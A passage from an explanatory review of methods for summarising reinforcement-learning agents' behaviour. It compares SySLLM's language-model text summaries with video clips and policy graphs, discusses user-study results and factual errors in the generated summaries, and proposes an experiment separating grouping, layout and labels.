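*SySLLM* (Admoni, Ben-Porat and Amir, 2025) replaced clips and graphs with a page of text. *From Actions to Words* (Admoni, Hallak and colleagues, 2026), presented at AAMAS, a conference on autonomous agents, extended the method to a more complex game.

A program with hand-written rules first turns every observation and action into a short description, for example that the agent faces a locked door with a key to its left. A language model, GPT-4 Turbo, then writes several candidate summaries from the descriptions of 50 episodes, an account of the task and a list of things to look for, such as recurring patterns and ways of handling obstacles. The program represents the meaning of each candidate as a list of numbers, averages these lists, and picks a candidate at a medium distance from the average, because candidates close to it tend to be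 too general and those far from it too specific. If the record is too long for the model, the model summarises parts of it and then summarises those summaries.

The user study compared this text with HIGHLIGHTS-DIV. It used three agents that had to find a key and open a door within 70 steps. One was efficient and succeeded in 93% of episodes, one could see only a 3 × 3 area and succeeded in 77%, and one acted at random and never succeeded. Admoni and colleagues recruited 200 people and analysed the answers of 192.

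In the first task, participants watched two minutes of an agent's behaviour and then rated both kinds of summary. The text scored higher on all eight questions, including clarity, completeness and accuracy, and 75.5% of participants chose it as the better summary for understanding the agent. The average strength of preference was 5.97 on a scale from 1 to 7, where 4 was neutral.

In the second task, each participant saw only one kind of summary and had to pick the matching agent from three 20-second videos. People did better than chance with both kinds, and accuracy did not differ significantly between them for any of the three agents. The kind with the higher estimated accuracy also varied by agent. For the short-sighted agent, people who read the text were significantly more confident than those who watched the clips.

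People clearly preferred the text, and for one agent they were more confident with it, but they didn't clearly do better with it on the task with right answers. The two summaries may still differ in how informative they are, because with about 96 people in each group, the study could easily have missed a true difference of ten percentage points. Matching a summary to a video is also fairly easy when one of the agents behaves at random.

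Participants' comments suggest why they liked the text. One wrote that it explained why the agent turned at seemingly random corners, and another valued it for revealing what happened "behind the scenes". But the language model was given only descriptions of observations, actions and rewards, with no access to the agent's neural network, so any reasons it gave were its own interpretation. People may prefer a summary because it offers reasons, whether or not those reasons are correct.

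### Checking the text for false statements

Admoni and colleagues asked graduate students with experience in reinforcement learning to watch videos of the agents and write their own summaries. The researchers then split all the summaries into single claims and counted a partial match as half. Averaged over eight agents, the model's text covered 84.0% of the students' claims, and the students' summaries supported 83.9% of the model's. Four of the eight agents fall below 80% on at least one of these scores, although the paper describes both as consistently above 80%. The lowest score is 68.7%, for coverage of the students' claims about the efficient agent.

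This is a useful check for invented behaviour, and it found some when all the experts rejected a claim that one agent often checks for walls around it. However, the experts saw only two minutes of video per agent, while the model had a much longer record, so they may have wrongly accepted or rejected claims that depend on episodes they didn't see. They also judged many claims only after reading them, which makes it easier to agree with something they wouldn't have noticed themselves.

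The full summary printed in the 2025 paper contains errors that a reader can find without watching the agent. It describes behaviour across 70 episodes, but the record contained 50. The number probably came from the prompt, which gives 70 as the maximum number of steps in an episode. The summary also describes the efficient agent as having a limited range of vision and needing to approach distant objects to detect them, but according to the same paper, that agent could see every cell in front of it. The prompt had asked the model to work out the agent's field of vision and suggested that it might be limited, so the model seems to have reported that suggestion as fact.

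A policy graph is easier to check than a verbal description. If an edge has a probability of 75%, anyone with the record can verify it by counting the transitions, and the number of observations shows how reliable the figure is. In a sentence such as "the courier usually heads straight for the door", "usually" could mean 60% or 99%. To check the sentence, someone has to define "heading straight for the door" precisely enough to count, which amounts to writing a predicate.

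Text and classifiers could therefore work well together. A language model could propose claims about an agent, classifiers could test each claim on episodes the model had not seen, and readers could see each claim alongside how often it held. *Semantic Feature Analysis* already tests features proposed by a language model in a similar way. Admoni and colleagues suggest adding clips of each pattern to the text, which would let readers check that a pattern occurs, but not how often.

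People's strong preference for text gives developers of graphs a reason to improve the wording of nodes and add a short written overview. But it doesn't justify dropping the graph, because the text gave people no measurable advantage in recognising agents and leaves out the probabilities they would need to make a forecast.

### Who chooses the vocabulary

Predicates can express only what their author thought to include, and using a language model doesn't remove this limit. SySLLM's hand-written rules determine which objects appear in the descriptions, and its prompt determines which patterns the model looks for. If the rules left out the colour of doors, no summary could show that the agent avoids red ones.

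Explaining an agent in terms of its own features doesn't solve the problem either. The images in Towers and colleagues' study highlighted what most influenced the agent's next action, but people who used them to identify the agent's goal did slightly worse than chance. For all four goals, the most popular answer was wrong. Towers and colleagues explain that such images work only if the features that matter for a goal in the neural network are the same ones people consider important. The agent's features may accurately describe its decisions but still suggest the wrong goal to a person.

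Amir and colleagues expect people and agents to represent the world differently, and they propose two sources for a shared vocabulary. Experts in the task can say which situations belong together. For a search-and-rescue robot, they might replace raw sensor readings with a map and the likelihood of a collapse in each area. Or researchers can ask many people to program their own agents for the same task. If many of these programs treat two situations differently, the programmers evidently thought the distinction mattered. This is a clever way to learn what people care about without asking them for a list, but it takes far more effort than an interview and leaves out anyone who can't program or work with a programmer.

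Both sources describe how people think the task works, so both can miss an agent's strange behavior. Amir and colleagues also want users to be able to ask questions in their own words after seeing a summary. Each question the system can't answer would then point to a missing predicate. A warehouse worker might ask which side the robot will pass on, while an engineer might ask what it does when a sensor fails, so a fixed list is unlikely to suit both.

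A sensible procedure would be to start with the questions of the people who will work with the agent, build a graph with the words those questions require, and add predicates until a surrogate agent behaves much like the original. The surrogate can show which predicates the graph still needs, as one did for CartPole. Letting people answer "none of these" when they match a situation to a node would also help, so that a gap in the vocabulary isn't mistaken for a reader's error.

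### An experiment to separate grouping, layout and labels

The CAPS study compared a graph that had verbal labels against graphs that didn't. Luss and colleagues compared methods that differed both in how they grouped states and in how they drew the groups, and SySLLM replaced both the groups and the pictures with prose. None of these comparisons can show whether people benefit from better groups, from seeing the groups as a graph, or from reading descriptions of them.

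An experiment could vary the grouping, the format and the labels separately. It would summarise the same agent with two groupings, such as the clusters from CAPS and the groups from APG Gen, each with about the same number of nodes. Half of the participants would see a graph, and half would see a table of the same transitions and probabilities. Within each half, half of the participants would get verbal labels, and the rest would get the numerical limits of each node, such as a position between −0.9 and −0.6. Without labels, participants would need these limits to find the right node.

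This gives eight versions, and each participant would see one. They would predict the agent's next action in randomly chosen states and its position several steps later, and look for a fault the researchers had planted. Some of the states should be rare but dangerous, and these should be scored separately. Participants would rate their confidence after every answer, which would show whether a version makes people more accurate or just more certain.

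If each person's result on a task is a single right or wrong answer, about 300 participants would give such a study an 80% chance of detecting an improvement from 60% to 75% correct for any one factor. The same people count towards all three comparisons because each factor divides all the participants into two halves. Finding out whether labels help more with one grouping than with the other would take about four times as many people for a difference of the same size. Asking each person several questions would reduce both numbers.
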